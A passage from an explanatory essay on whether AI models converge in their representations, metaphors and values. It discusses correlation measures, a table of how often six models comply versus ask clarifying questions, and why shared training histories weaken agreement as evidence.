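where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of inputs. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs, this is 1 per cent. After the correction, the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of inputs mostly disappeared, while agreement about near neighbours remained. The models agree that dogs belong near wolves, but not on how far apart to put them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that this contrast is still hard to interpret, since the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

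*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects, on philosophical grounds, that correlations can't establish what a representation is about. As with the frog that snaps at flies, two networks might group the same pictures for different reasons, and the difference would show only on pictures where those reasons led to different groupings.

Language models also give similar answers to questions with no right answer. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or, less often, to a weaver. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) found that post-training makes a model concentrate on a few answers, and that the answers of one family of models can predict which ones another family will concentrate on.

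Models can use the same metaphors without sharing values. Two assistants could both call time a river and still disagree about whether to lie to a dying man. Mazeika's team found that larger models ranked outcomes more alike when forced to choose, but models can act quite differently when they have other options. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested six leading models on 100 requests in which values conflicted.

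| Model | Fully complied | Asked a question instead |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 96% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 42% |
| Opus 4.7 | 35% | 60% |

These differences are large, but most concern whether to check with the user before acting. That could reflect a different value, such as caution, or just a different habit with ambiguous requests. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for disagreement more deliberately. It generated a huge number of scenarios that set one value against another, rewrote them to push models towards one side, and searched for cases where leading models responded differently. This method is good at finding differences but exaggerates how common they are in ordinary use.

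### Runs that share a past

Neither animals nor AI models come from fully independent runs. All life on Earth shares ancestors, and Blount and colleagues note that inherited genes and ways of developing can predispose even distant relatives to evolve similar features. Octopuses and humans both have neurons that use dopamine and serotonin, so even their brains did not evolve entirely independently. Today's language models share much of their training text, nearly all use similar architectures, and some learn from text that other models wrote. People compared time to a river long before language models existed, so 25 models could easily have learned the metaphor from the same books.

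A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If n results have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information about the overall average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. Twelve runs with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones, and a thousand such runs are still worth only about two. Nobody knows the right value of ρ for the social motives of animals or the values of chatbots.

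Whether shared history is a problem depends on the question. McCoy and colleagues gave their 100 copies the same pretrained weights because they wanted to know what could happen from that starting point. Their runs are good evidence about that training recipe, but not about gradient descent on other data. Similarly, Lenski's experiment shows what selection does to one kind of bacterium in flasks, and leaves open what it would do on another planet.

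A shared past also weakens agreement as evidence more than it weakens disagreement. Two chatbots may give the same answer because they were trained on the same books. But when copies with the same data and the same pretrained weights reach opposite conclusions about the doctor and the lawyer, their shared past can't explain the difference. By the same logic, problem-solving in both crows and octopuses is better evidence of a general tendency than problem-solving in two species of crow, and a match between a model trained only on text and one trained only on images is stronger evidence than a match between two chatbots. Even those two models are not fully independent, because both learned from what people chose to write down or photograph.
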